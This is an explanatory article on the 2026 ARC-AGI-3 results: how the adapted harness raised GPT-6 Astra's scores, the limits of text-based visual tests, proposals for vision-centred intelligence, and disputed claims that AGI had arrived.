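Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

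With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That meets ARC Prize's definition for these games if efficiency is measured in actions, but probably not if it is measured in money. The best run cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game.

A high score also doesn't require a general system. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner a year later scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built, and they would not be expected to transcribe speech or read an X-ray. The Decoder, a news site, similarly accuses the large AI companies of tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic.

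### Why the setup changes the score

A *harness* is the software around a model that determines what the model receives at each step and what it keeps from earlier steps. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep any notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long.

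OpenAI had looked into the difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its notes and a record of past moves. The oldest moves also disappeared once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

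For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than how hard the model thought:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapted harness uses features that any developer can switch on, and ARC Prize's description of it mentions nothing that would tell the model how to win a particular game. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores therefore mostly reflects how well the model manages when it has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the adapted harness arguably allows a fairer comparison with the human players. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system together with its built-in tools, provided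 the people in the comparison had the same tools.

Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher than Sol's score. Other models also score higher with a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

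Neither harness tests whether a model retains what it learns after a game ends. The model uses the notes and the preserved reasoning for the game in progress, and playing doesn't change its parameters, so a system could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still get zero for storing long-term memories.

### How visual the games are

People play ARC-AGI-3 by looking at coloured shapes on a screen. Models receive each frame as text, with symbols for the squares of the grid, so they don't use an image encoder. They still have to reason about space to work out from the symbols that a block has moved or that a wall is in the way. But they never have to find an object in an image, a task on which multimodal models make many of their mistakes.

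This makes the comparison with people uneven, though it isn't clear which side benefits. Most people would find the games much harder as pages of symbols, while a model might do worse with screenshots. GPT-5 did far worse on music when given sheet music instead of text notation. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 40 points below people on the ordinary scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, despite its near-perfect score on the games. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world, but almost no evidence that it can interpret one visually.

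### The case for a separate visual route

Vision doesn't count for much in the AGI score either. A model with no visual ability would lose the ten points for vision, four for visual working memory and a few more elsewhere, so it could still score around 80%.

In *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper that grew out of a computer vision workshop, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) think vision deserves a larger role. They ask how much general ability could come from visual experience, either before a system learns language or alongside it. They note that advanced eyes appeared about half a billion years ago and human language only very recently. This suggests vision may be more than an input channel, though many animals see extremely well without being generally intelligent.

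Their practical argument is stronger. An MLLM learns from images, captions and written instructions together, so it is hard to tell which of its abilities come from the images. To find out, researchers would need systems that learn mainly from visual data and tests that don't reward knowledge from text.

The contributors disagree about what such a system would look like. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study of Veo 3's maze-solving and edge detection, expects video generators to become general vision models, much as language models came to handle most language tasks. Geirhos argues that a classifier can recognise a cow from the grass around it, but a generator also has to depict the cow correctly. Yuki Asano objects that video models learn from collections that people have already gathered, cut up and shuffled. Asano wants a system that learns continuously from what it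 sees, without labels, and can tell when something is new.

These views lead to different tests. Geirhos would test a model on a wide range of visual tasks for which it had no specific training. Asano would follow a system over days or months and check what it remembered, which neither ARC-AGI-3 nor an ordinary image benchmark does. A third contributor, Aditi Raghunathan, would ask for several solutions to an open-ended problem, such as a design for an object, and check that they work, differ in structure and don't copy the training data. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively, because judgements of quality vary so much between people and fields.

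So far these frameworks are proposals. The controlled training studies support part of the premise, since visual training improved spatial reasoning on written questions. But they also found that language helped vision far more than the reverse, which is a reason to doubt that vision alone would lead to general intelligence.

### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the research organisation AGI Society, points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. The paper compares the published evidence on the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from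 Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI. It concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that GPT-6 Astra had never taken some of the proposed ones.

The verdict depends on the standard:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Very strong on many tasks, but no agreed list | Arguable either way |
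| AGI score | Full marks on ten abilities | No published profile; well below people on everyday scenes | Very unlikely |
| DeepMind's profile | At least the human median on ten faculties | No published profile; the same weakness in vision | Unlikely |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning new games as efficiently as people | Fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, with the adapted harness | Met for these games |
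| OpenAI's own definition | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Mixed results on tests of practical work | Undecided |

The one clear success is on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, doesn't accept it as proof of AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not show AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, in a comment quoted by TNW, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

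OpenAI's own definition is the natural standard for judging Brockman's claim. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, its own test of professional work. OpenAI did report other results, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show whether the model outperforms people at most jobs.

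In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, called the model impressive but rejected the claim of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because that standard allows two failures, a system could meet it and still fail the AGI score, which allows none.

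The AGI Society also asked which system deserves the credit. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra had only formalised and checked it. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but counting it towards GPT-6 Astra's generality would repeat the mistake of treating a dispatcher and its specialists as one model.
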